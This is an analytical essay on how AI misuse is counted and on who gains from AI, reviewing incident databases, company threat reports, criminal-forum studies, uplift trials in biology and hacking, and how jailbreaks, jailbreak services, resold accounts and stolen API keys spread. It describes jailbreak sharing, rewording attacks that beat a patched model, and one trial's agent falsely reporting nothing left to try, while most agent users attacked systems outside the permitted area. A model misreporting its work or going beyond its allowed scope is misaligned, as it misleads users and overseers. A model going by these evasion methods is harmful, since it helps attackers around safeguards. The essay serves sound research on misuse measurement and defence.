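The monitor's entries vary in size as much as those in the AI Incident Database. Chinese police announced ten separate cases of people spreading fake videos and stories, and the monitor lists them as one incident. It also lists a Google report on attackers around the world as a single incident, titled *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks*.

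The monitor is more useful for following the news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses it to track how press attention shifts among 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention.

### Why none of them records skill

An OECD entry lists the type of harm, the industry, who was affected and sometimes how independently the AI system acted, but it has no field for the attacker. The MIT tracker distinguishes harm caused by people from harm caused by AI, but doesn't rate the people's skill. The AI Incident Database lists the name of whoever used the system if it is known, and otherwise uses a label such as "Malicious actors".

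Future records may not be much better. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), Perset, Aranda and Rispal propose a standard form for the OECD, which governments could also adopt. It has 29 items, seven of them compulsory. The form has fields for the role, email address and affiliation of the person reporting the incident, but none for details of the person who caused it. One compulsory item is how the AI system contributed to the harm, and a single option covers "overreliance and intentional misuse", so a report about a lawyer who trusted a chatbot's invented citations could give the same answer as a report about a fraudster.

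The omission is understandable. Perset and colleagues took their items from four existing schemes, including a portal for product recalls. People investigating a faulty product want to know about the product, and there is usually no attacker to describe.

Even if incident records had a field for the attacker's skill, it would often be empty. The AI developer was unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023, according to Booth. Atherton told him that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the press reports Meta's part in it but not which tools the scammers used. A reporter who can't find out which model someone used will rarely know how good that person was at using it.

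### Counting the cases that companies publish

Companies can see much more than journalists because they have users' prompts, but their reports are hard to add together. Google mostly describes what known groups did over several months, while OpenAI and Anthropic describe separate operations. The same people can also appear in more than one company's records. For example, Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operation after OpenAI warned it about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service.

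A count within one report avoids most of these problems. The table below covers the cyber and influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report and counts each separately labelled operation once. An operation is state-linked if Anthropic connects it to a government body or state-run media, criminal if its main aim was illegal profit, and individual if one person ran it with no known sponsor. Two more rows cover a political movement and companies that sell political influence. Operations are listed as unclear if Anthropic doesn't establish who was behind them.

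| Type of actor | Cyber | Influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Criminal | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Company selling influence | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Political movement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **All** | **6** | **9** | **15** |

The unclear cases are the Kenyan operation and the Chinese exploit foundry, which Anthropic doesn't tie to any agency.

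State-linked operations make up a third of the total, but that share depends on how operations are counted. Anthropic groups four users who worked for Russian state media into one case, and three Iranian propaganda institutions into another. If all seven were counted separately, the share would rise to half, or ten of twenty operations.

The choice of topics affects the state-linked share just as much. Anthropic's report also covers surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Nearly all the surveillance cases involved state-aligned organisations, so including them would raise the share, while including the scams would probably lower it. OpenAI's February 2026 report has a different mix, with two scams, four covert influence operations and one attempt, probably Chinese, to approach American officials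 and analysts.

"State-linked" also doesn't mean skilled. Only one of the five state-linked operations in the table involved breaking into computers. In another, a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic used Claude to write radio scripts and employment contracts, and to score his staff's articles. The Iranian institutions used it for manuals, campaign plans and official paperwork. These people may have been good at propaganda, but their work required no technical skill.

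The fifteen include no ordinary users. One of the two individuals was the French-speaking hacktivist. The other was a man in rural Bangladesh who produced at least 300 fake news stories in support of a political party that had lost power. He wrote, or had a model write, a program that requested the stories from Claude in batches.

### What a total of bans would add

A company's total of banned accounts would include the misuse that was too ordinary to publish, but it would be a poor count of people. The man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, so he would appear in Anthropic's total 29 times, while a whole office might have used a single banned company account.

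Users can also break the rules without hurting anyone. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, for example, and the propagandists there got round this with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location. An Iranian student who did the same to get help with an essay could presumably lose the account too. Readers could learn little about attackers from a count of banned accounts that included both, unless the company listed the reasons for the bans.

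Reports of child sexual abuse material matter a great deal because they cover a serious harm that seldom appears in threat-intelligence reports. But they have a similar problem, since one offender can upload hundreds of files. The number of reports or files is therefore a poor measure of how many offenders there are, and an even poorer guide to whether they had to get past a safeguard.

### How misuse drops out of the record

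A case goes through several stages before the public hears about it. First, somebody has to notice the misuse. Anthropic learned of two of its nine influence operations through tips, one from OpenAI and the other from researchers who investigate the Russian mercenary group Wagner. It might have found them later by itself, but there are probably other operations that nobody has reported. Stolen access keys make detection harder because the attacker's requests appear under the key owner's name. The French-speaking hacktivist worked this way for a month.

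The company then has to find out who is responsible. Anthropic says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. Investigators often depend on the operators' carelessness instead. The Iranian propagandists tried to hide where they were, but repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. Anthropic might have put a more discreet group in the "unclear" row or mistaken it for a few unrelated users.

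The company then chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic chose cases that "aren't typical misuse", which makes sense for a report meant to warn other companies, since they would learn little from a familiar scam. But this makes the published cases more varied and ambitious than the average case.

Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents, and that people submit only some of the resulting stories to the database. Someone who has lost their savings to a romance scam may not want to talk to a reporter. European and Californian laws now require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones.

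AI incident databases are especially likely to miss cyberattacks, because victims usually can't see that an intruder used AI. The press then reports an ordinary break-in, and the case never enters the database. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies very few recent incidents as cyberattacks, but this is weak evidence that they are rare.

Finally, people can use a model that nobody monitors. Some do this deliberately by running an open-weight model on their own machines, while others do it unknowingly. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, so Anthropic never received those requests, including any from criminals.

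A low count of misuse cases, or even a count of zero, is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. The models' safeguards may have worked, few attackers may have had access, or those who did may have avoided detection.

### An invented example

These stages can greatly distort the apparent ratio of unskilled to skilled attackers. Suppose 10,000 unskilled people and 100 skilled ones misuse a model. The company catches 5,000 of the unskilled and 10 of the skilled, then publishes five cases of each so that its report covers a range of threats.

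| | Unskilled | Skilled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse the model | 10,000 | 100 | 100 to 1 |
| Caught | 5,000 | 10 | 500 to 1 |
| Published | 5 | 5 | 1 to 1 |

The company hasn't lied, but its published cases and its bans can each mislead someone who sees only one of them. The published cases make skilled attackers seem as common as unskilled ones, which overstates their share, while the bans make skilled attackers seem five times rarer than they are.

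The number of published cases is the true number multiplied by the chance that a case is caught and the chance that the company publishes a case it has caught. That gives 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 5 for unskilled attackers and 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 for skilled ones.

A reader who knew how the company chooses which cases to publish could work back to the second row of the table, but no further. If there were really 1,000 skilled attackers and the company caught only 1% of them, it would still catch ten and publish five, and every number it could report would be the same. But the true ratio of low-skill to skilled attackers would be 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1.

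Trends in a company's published cases are also unreliable. If the company publishes five cases involving low-skill attackers and five involving experts every year, its reports will show a steady balance even while one of the groups doubles in size.

### Which claims about numbers hold up

Incident records and company reports best support claims that something happens at all, because one well-documented case is enough. Anthropic's report shows that people working for the Russian, Iranian and Emirati governments have used Claude, and that one person with a model can run an operation that used to need a team. Its counts are also good minimums, so there were at least five state-linked cyber and influence operations on Claude, and presumably more.

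Fraud and impersonation also appear to be the most commonly reported kind of malicious use. The MIT tracker and Atherton's latest batch both support this, although they share the same source. This supports the view that everyday misuse deserves more attention, but it is mainly evidence about what reaches the press.

Unskilled misusers almost certainly far outnumber skilled ones. The best evidence comes from outside the databases, in studies of everyone who used a product in a certain way. The Delft team found 839 users getting sexualised images of real people from Grok, and they may outnumber everyone involved in the fifteen operations Anthropic reported.

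The evidence doesn't support any particular ratio of low-skill attackers to expert adversaries, or a claim that either group is growing faster. It also doesn't show what share of misuse is the work of states. States account for a third of the cases Anthropic selected, but that share may not hold for all misuse of Anthropic's models, let alone for misuse of every company's models.

### What a usable dataset would record

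The most useful change would be for companies to publish a random sample of the accounts they ban for misuse, alongside the notable cases. A few hundred accounts would be enough to show roughly what typical misuse looks like. The companies could remove names and dangerous details.

Each entry should describe a person or group and give the number of accounts they used, so that 29 accounts in Bangladesh aren't counted as 29 attackers. It should record domain skill and evasion skill separately, with the evidence for each, and allow "unknown" as an answer. It should also state what the model contributed, what the person could probably have done without it, how many victims there were and how much they lost. It should give the dates of both the misuse and the ban, and say whether a detector, a tip or a news story led to the discovery, so that readers can tell a rise in misuse from an improvement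 in detection.

Even a complete record of banned accounts would leave out the misusers a company didn't detect. Booth reports that Simon Mylius, the researcher behind the MIT tracker, is working with others on a way to interpret incident data using methods from disease surveillance. Epidemiologists have the same problem because many sick people never see a doctor, so they estimate what fraction of cases clinics record.

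AI companies could estimate what fraction of misuse they catch by hiring testers of known skill to misuse a model under controlled conditions, without telling the team that looks for misuse. In the invented example, the company would find that it catches half of the unskilled testers and a tenth of the skilled ones. Dividing the 5,000 unskilled and 10 skilled attackers it really caught by those rates would give the true numbers, 10,000 and 100.

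The estimate for skilled attackers would be rough because, with only about ten caught, chance alone could put it anywhere from about 40 to 160. Hired testers may also be easier to catch than a real intelligence service. If so, the company would still underestimate how many skilled attackers it has.

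## Whether AI helps beginners more than experts

Criminal forums and controlled trials provide better evidence of who gains most from AI than counts of attackers, which don't show whether someone who used a model could have managed the same attack without it.

Hughes and colleagues made the most thorough study of the forums. They took 97,895 threads from the Cambridge archive of forum posts, all containing words such as "Claude" or "vibe coding" and begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads and noted the themes in each, and one of them then read more than 20,000 further discussions. An earlier forum study had covered 160 threads. The team later extended its collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575.

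### What forum users got out of AI

In the first two years after ChatGPT came out, sellers on the forums advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly without safeguards and often with extra training on hacking material. Members kept asking for free access, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with these products. Many complained that the chatbots couldn't write working code without a lot of expert guidance. When one much-publicised product closed, the people who claimed to have built it wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Interest has declined since early 2024.

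Ordinary chatbots were more useful, but mostly to people who could already program, who used them to look up errors and write routine code, often for a legal job or a hobby. Beginners had a harder time. One member warned that people who don't know the basics can't tell which part of a program has broken and will struggle to ask the chatbot to fix it. Another posted a guide to disguising malware with a chatbot's help, and a more experienced member replied that threat analysts could do a day's work in an hour if this was the next generation of malware.

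Beginners have an alternative to the chatbot, which explains much of this. The forums are full of ready-made scripts, and a script known to work is more useful than a new one that might fail. Hughes and colleagues also found that many newcomers wanted company as much as knowledge, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for friends who hack. The forum members who changed their methods most worked in spam, fake accounts and romance fraud, where success depends on producing a lot of text and pictures.

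AI use spread quickly from January 2026, when forum members began adopting Claude for coding in large numbers, as ordinary programmers were doing. The collection grew by about 77,000 threads in seven months, after about 98,000 in the previous three years, although the archive itself may also have grown. Members still used AI mainly for general programming, and newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. More people now had programs they didn't understand well enough to maintain. Others announced finishing a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

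AI can increase the harm criminals do even if it doesn't increase their profits. If every spammer can produce five times as much spam, none of them gains an advantage over the others, but their victims still receive more of it. The forum posts are therefore better evidence of which criminals are gaining an advantage than of how much harm they do.

### What the forums may have missed

Anyone can join the forums in the study, so the study provides little evidence about closed criminal groups and none about intelligence services. Some of the activity may have moved to Telegram or Discord. People who succeed may also keep quiet, since a post could attract competitors or the police.

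Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had made many beginners capable, someone would be selling them tutorials, tools and services, as happened with earlier techniques. They found very little of this. Members also had reason to boast, since anyone who could show a reliable way of turning beginners into hackers would have been famous on the forums. This is a good argument against thousands of silent successes, but a weaker one against a few dozen. It is also weaker for free agent frameworks, because someone who can download one and type in a two-word goal doesn't need to buy a tutorial.

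The researchers used a language model to help find relevant threads. About 80% of the threads it picked concerned AI and coding, but the model was nearly always wrong about the details, including whether AI had helped someone past an obstacle. The team discarded those labels and relied on its own reading, so it can't say what percentage of beginners succeeded with AI. The findings for 2026 are less reliable than the earlier ones because the model picked 548 of the 575 threads, and the team had already found that threads chosen this way gave a misleading picture of what most members were doing.

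Skilled members may also have overstated their gains. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which experienced programmers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it. A trial is needed to find out whether AI is helping forum members, because their posts can only show who thinks it is.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone attempted five tasks that modelled parts of the work of making a virus, without being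 taught how. Three of the tasks formed the main sequence.

Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence, compared with five of those without them (6.6%). The models ran without the filters that companies add to block dangerous questions, so safeguards don't explain the result.

With only nine finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. They calculate that the trial, at the completion rate they saw, had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from using the model.

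The model group did make more progress along the way, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the team estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

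Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from a description. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models lost some confidence in them, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

Real attackers would find some things harder than these volunteers did, because the laboratory supplied the volunteers' equipment and materials. Other things would be easier, because an attacker could ask a friend for help or work through the night. The models in the study are also well over a year old.

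### Novices at a computer

Models helped much more in a trial that involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 novices working on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten of the novices came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between having models and only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, could program, and typically did one task each, either with models or without.

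Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, which is about three and a half times as high. But the paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the phrase.

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, as the paper indicates where it gives the uncertainty range (2.63 to 6.87). The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy they are 5 ÷ 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives about 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which is 3.6 times the starting level. The same odds ratio produces a smaller relative gain when accuracy starts higher. Starting from 50%, it would raise accuracy to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

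Novices with models still got more than four out of five answers wrong, and they were bad at judging which ones. When they said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45%, compared with about 35% for novices without models.

The novices with models beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. That comparison slightly favors the novices, because the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. Many novices evidently ignored good advice or didn't know how to ask for it.

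Models made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where people scored 53% with them and 58% without. The organisers had given everyone the research paper that the problem was based on. The result isn't very reliable, because they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, but it resembles what happened on the crime forums. A model adds little for someone who already has a good source.

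The trials' results probably differ so much because answering a written problem takes only information, and a model can supply nearly all of it. In the laboratory, a novice also had to carry out the work and notice when something had gone wrong.

Two later trials asked novices only to plan attacks. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied people with some basic science education but no degree in the relevant field. The participants wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. The researchers, from Amazon and the consulting firm Nemesys Insights, had decided beforehand how large an improvement would count as material. Only the radiological plans improved by that much.

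Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller exercise in which ten novices planned with the company's new model, Beam, and ten with an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help with a biological weapon, but the trial was too small to support much of a conclusion and had no group without AI. It tested whether releasing Beam would add to what novices could already get from Kimi K3, which is a reasonable question for a company to ask but differs from the question in this section.

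None of these four trials gave a model to trained biologists, so they can show whether AI helps beginners but not whether it helps beginners more than it helps experts.

### Trials of hacking at different skill levels

Hacking trials come closer to answering that question. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one run for the research organisation RAND and the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers divided 157 people into novices and more technical participants, and gave half of them AI models. Everyone attempted three practice attacks, each a chain of steps.

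AI raised the completion rate for the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Beginners therefore seem to have gained more, but the differences were small enough to have arisen by chance. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

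The novices' advantage was largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI taught people enough to get started, or encouraged them to keep going, more than it helped with every step. In the laboratory trial, people with models also began more of the tasks and got further into them. This might worry a provider even if few novices finish, because many people who give up on hacking presumably do so early.

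AI helped beginners much more than experts in a trial of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recorded 24 novices and 24 experts as they worked on two programs, and measured each person's "understanding rate", or score divided by the time taken. With a model, novices roughly doubled their rate and reached the experts' level, while experts hardly improved. The novices gained mainly because the model could summarise what each part of a program did.

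This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI multiplies whatever skill a person already has. If it did, the experts' rate would have doubled as well. But the task suits models unusually well, since they can give novices a summary of unfamiliar code that experts can produce unaided. The result may not apply to a long break-in, where the attacker has to decide what to do next.

In the most recent trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 40 people in pairs by their experience of penetration testing and gave one person in each pair a coding agent. Each participant had eight hours to attack a copy of the same practice network. Those with the agent found an average of 15.3 weaknesses, compared with 5.6 for those without. More importantly, 13 of the 20 people with the agent got from the outer part of the network into its internal systems, compared with 3 of the 20 without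 it.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent by itself. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average person found with its help, but it never reached the internal systems because it kept working on a website that led nowhere. One participant's agent started down the same path until the participant told it to go back to another target, and from there it got in. Another participant believed the agent's report that there was nothing left to try, and stopped.

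The highest score in the trial, 158, went to someone working without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. This shows that some people can still beat everyone who has a fairly good agent. It doesn't show that AI is useless to the best hackers, because the top scorer might have done even better with the agent. Two people without AI also got into the internal systems by a route that none of the AI users managed to exploit. Of the 13 AI users who got in, 12 used the same entry point.

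The agent also made people less careful. Three-quarters of the people with the agent attacked systems outside the permitted area, compared with a tenth of those without it. This might not matter to a vandal, but it would matter to a spy who wants to remain unnoticed, so some of the benefit may be worth less to skilled attackers than the scores suggest.

Yu and colleagues don't report how the gain varied with experience. Their trial is good evidence that a person and an agent can do more together than either can alone, but it doesn't show how much the person needs to know.

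### What agents changed within a few months

RAND's first trial was out of date almost as soon as it ended, because the participants who had AI used it as a chatbot and still had to carry out the attack themselves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running models that were publicly available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no one with a chatbot had finished in eight hours, for less than $20 in total.

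The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anybody who can install Claude Code could now do the same. They also conclude that novices will soon be able to break into many systems whose owners haven't fixed known flaws, if they can't already. Novices used to need someone else's script for this, but an agent can write one as needed.

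The second test shows what an agent can do with simple instructions, not what beginners would achieve, because the researchers did not recruit novices. Some beginners would presumably give up during installation or choose a hopeless target. Nobody was defending the practice systems, either. On a real network, defenders may notice the attack and shut it down, and they may have AI too.

Even so, the second test changes how to read the first. In 2025, a beginner with AI still had to do much of the attack. By spring 2026, an agent could do the whole attack on an undefended system, and the user's skill hardly mattered. Skill probably still matters where an agent gets stuck, as it did in the trial by Yu and colleagues.

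### Three ways to measure a gain

People who disagree about whether beginners or experts gain more from AI are often measuring different things. They may measure relative gain, which is how many times better someone becomes, or absolute gain, which is how many points their score rises. A third measure is whether someone improves enough for their attack to work.

Suppose we could score attackers from 0 to 100, and that breaking into a certain bank takes a score of 60:

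| | Without AI | With AI | Relative gain | Absolute gain | Can break into the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beginner** | 5 | 20 | 4 times | 15 points | No, with or without AI |
| **Expert** | 50 | 75 | 1.5 times | 25 points | Only with AI |

AI makes the beginner four times better and the expert only 50% better, but the expert gains more in absolute terms and is the only one who becomes a danger to the bank. A headline that gave only the relative gains would be accurate but would lead the bank's security team to focus on the beginner.

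Now suppose that breaking into a village dentist's computer requires a score of only 15. The expert could already do this without AI, but the beginner can do it only with AI's help. The model and each person's gain are the same as before, but this time the beginner is the new threat. Whether AI helps beginners or experts more therefore depends partly on how hard the target is to break into.

Differences in the difficulty of the attacks explain some of the disagreement between the trials. Some technical participants in RAND's first trial could carry out the easiest attack without AI, so AI mostly helped novices do it too. The harder attacks were beyond even experts in 2025. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, a few people could break into the internal systems without AI, and most could with it.

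In one hacking contest, whether AI helped weaker or stronger teams more depended on the measure. The contest, NeuroGrid, was a three-day event on the training platform Hack The Box in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the others, and that the AI teams' advantage in the share of challenges solved was largest among lower-ranked teams. But Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports from the same contest that experienced teams had sizeable productivity gains while less skilled teams did worse.

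Both accounts can be accurate, because solving more challenges isn't the same as getting more done in the time. But the contest is weaker evidence than the trials, because teams appear to have chosen whether to enter with AI, and those who could set up an agent may already have been better hackers.

The threshold matters most to a potential victim, because an attack that nearly works usually does little harm. But the other two measures can give an early warning. The novices in the biology laboratory rarely finished the main sequence, but they got further with models than without. If better models keep adding to that progress, completion rates could stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, as they seem to have done for RAND's harder attacks.

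### How the forum study and Anthropic can both be right

Hughes and colleagues write that AI has done little for beginners, while Anthropic announced in September 2026 that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. These statements conflict less than they seem to, partly because the first is about what usually happens and the second is about what can happen.

Suppose 10,000 beginners on the forums try to use AI for hacking, and it turns 20 of them into serious attackers. Hughes and colleagues would be right that AI had done little for beginners, since 9,980 of them failed. Anthropic would also be right that a serious attack no longer takes an expert, and it could publish several of the 20 cases as proof. A researcher who read one thread from each of 575 randomly chosen beginners would have about a 30% chance of missing all 20. That chance would be higher if successful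 attackers posted less than the others.

Hughes and colleagues ask whether AI gives a beginner more than a ready-made script would, while Anthropic asks how many skilled people an operation would have needed without AI. A criminal who uses AI to run a hundred old scripts against a hundred companies has gained no new ability by the first standard, but has replaced a team by the second.

Timing may explain some of the difference too. Most of the threads the Cambridge team read date from before 2026, and at that time beginners mainly had chatbots. Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company reports that methods it first saw in a state-sponsored campaign had since spread to every type of attacker it investigated.

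Anthropic's conclusion contradicts that of Hughes and colleagues if it means that most beginners can now carry out sophisticated attacks. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show this, because the company chose its most notable cases and several of the attackers in them were probably skilled. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have found real uses for AI and kept quiet, so they avoid the opposite overstatement, that AI can't make any beginner dangerous.

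The forum archive could show whether the Cambridge finding that beginners gain little still holds. It covers more than 15 years, so researchers could identify members whose old posts show they couldn't write a working program, and see what they do now. If many of them had begun selling access to company networks that no ready-made script could have breached, the finding would no longer be true.

Anthropic's claim needs to be tested in a trial with defenders. Researchers could give novices and experts the same up-to-date agent and have them attack a practice network while a security team watched it. If the experts often succeeded and the novices almost never did, that would show that sophisticated attacks on defended networks still require sophisticated attackers. The case of the Russian-speaking criminal who broke into more than 600 firewalls suggests that this is a real possibility, since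 he had a lot of success against careless owners but moved on when a network had decent defences. But that was in early 2026, and RAND's two studies show that much can change in a few months.

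## How methods pass from skilled attackers to unskilled ones

Trials compare what beginners and experts can do by themselves, but online a beginner can use methods an expert has worked out. If one skilled person finds a way past a model's safeguards and posts it, thousands of people without that skill can use it. A provider therefore can't treat skilled and unskilled attackers as separate problems unless methods stay with the people who discover them.

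Methods and access spread by several routes:

| Route | What the user gets | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks shared free online | Evasion skill | The provider fixes the weakness |
| Paid jailbreak services | Evasion skill and a simple website | The provider fixes the weakness, or the service closes |
| Resold accounts | A way round identity and regional checks | The provider closes the account |
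| Stolen keys | Computing power in someone else's name | The owner replaces the key |
| Public agent frameworks | Some domain skill | The model behind the framework refuses |
| Modified open-weight models | A model that rarely refuses | Almost nothing, once people have copies |

### Jailbreaks shared for free

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and various websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 had posted only one. Another 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine each. These 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, supplied about 250 jailbreaks, or roughly 18% of the collection. The busiest account posted 36 in 250 days. The people who posted the jailbreaks didn't necessarily invent them.

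Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families were small, averaging two accounts and 42 days between the first and last posts. The larger families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people pass on and adapt the jailbreaks that work. That is plausible, but some of the difference in duration arises because the gap between the first and last posts tends to grow with the number of posts. A late post also doesn't prove that the jailbreak still worked.

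Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord, then reached prompt-collecting websites an average of 23 days later. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, apparently because its users had asked one another to keep it off public platforms, where it might be noticed. From September 2023, the websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks. Some websites offered a jailbreak and a model together, so visitors no longer had to copy anything.

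In November 2023 OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 that resisted most of the collection. The average success rate of the main jailbreak families fell from 67% with the June version to 10%. But when the researchers made small changes to the wording, the success rate of the most effective jailbreak rose from 48% to 86%. A fix could therefore stop people who pasted in an old jailbreak unchanged, but not necessarily someone who edited it.

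### Whether beginners need to copy

Early models were so easy to jailbreak that many beginners didn't need an expert's help. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half of them rated themselves as having little expertise. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the story, and the model refused. Many novices then invented a jailbreak that worked, but some never did. The self-rated experts got more detailed answers and succeeded more often, but 41 of them imitated jailbreaks they already knew, so part of their expertise was knowing what to copy. The novices' ideas were more varied, perhaps because they had seen fewer examples.

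Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) also found little sign of special skill in a larger study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They sampled about 104,000 conversations from a collection of more than two million and measured features such as length, range of vocabulary and predictability. By most of these measures, jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, even at hacking events where people had gathered to test models.

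This finding is weaker than it looks because Creo and colleagues counted any conversation with a toxic message from the user as a jailbreak attempt. That measure could include someone who swore at a chatbot and might miss someone who politely tricked it into giving dangerous advice. A clever method can also be written in simple words. Creo and colleagues also warn that researchers could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that ordinary people then copy.

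Both studies mostly concern models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. If almost anyone can invent a jailbreak, copying one saves little effort. Better safeguards should reduce the number of people who get through, but those who can't do it unaided will probably depend more on methods shared by the few who can. Most people who write jailbreaks do it for fun or out of curiosity, but someone who wants to cause harm can use what they post.

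### Many services on a few models

Some people sold access to a jailbroken model instead of giving the method away. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of nine underground markets and forums and two public sites that host chatbots. The search found 14 paid services and 198 free projects from 2023 that would write malicious code, fraudulent emails or fake websites.

Lin and colleagues traced all 198 free projects and seven of the paid services to only eight models. Four were OpenAI's, two were Anthropic's, and two were open-weight models that someone had altered to refuse less. Most of the people offering these chatbots had therefore built little more than a simple web page in front of a jailbroken model or one with few restrictions.

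The paid services cost between $5 and $199, while one malicious program on the same markets cost $399. WormGPT, the best known of these services, took in about $28,000 from 84 payments in less than two months, so it probably had few customers relative to its fame. The free projects seem to have reached far more people. On one of the two public sites, they averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular non-malicious chatbots.

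Relying on so few models made the services fragile. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the paid services stopped working. By March, only four of the nine paid services the researchers had obtained were still available. More of the free projects survived, with 70% still up on one public site and 86% on the other, even though Lin and colleagues had reported them to both sites the previous autumn.

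Hughes and colleagues found that people on the crime forums mostly adopted mainstream AI products rather than tools built for crime. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that both criminals and state-backed groups were using ordinary commercial models. Many attackers now want to buy access to those models without giving their own names or paying full price.

### Stolen keys and resold accounts

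Companies that build a model into their own software use an API key, a long password that the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. Many customers accidentally leave their keys exposed in places such as public code, phone apps or website chatbots. According to Anthropic, thieves constantly search for them, and some criminal groups now do nothing else. They sell the keys to brokers, who supply fraudulent resellers. The resellers use one key until it reaches its limit and then switch to the next.

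Anthropic says that a stolen key gives an attacker "loot", "compute" and "cover". The attacker can sell the key, use computing power at its owner's expense, and send requests that appear to come from the owner. The final buyer needs no skill for any of this and may see only a website offering cheap access to a model.

One attacker linked to ShinyHunters used a key stolen from a victim for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that the attacker broke into. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that went after AI companies, switched to one company's keys as soon as it had them and kept attacking that company, which was presumably paying for part of the attack.

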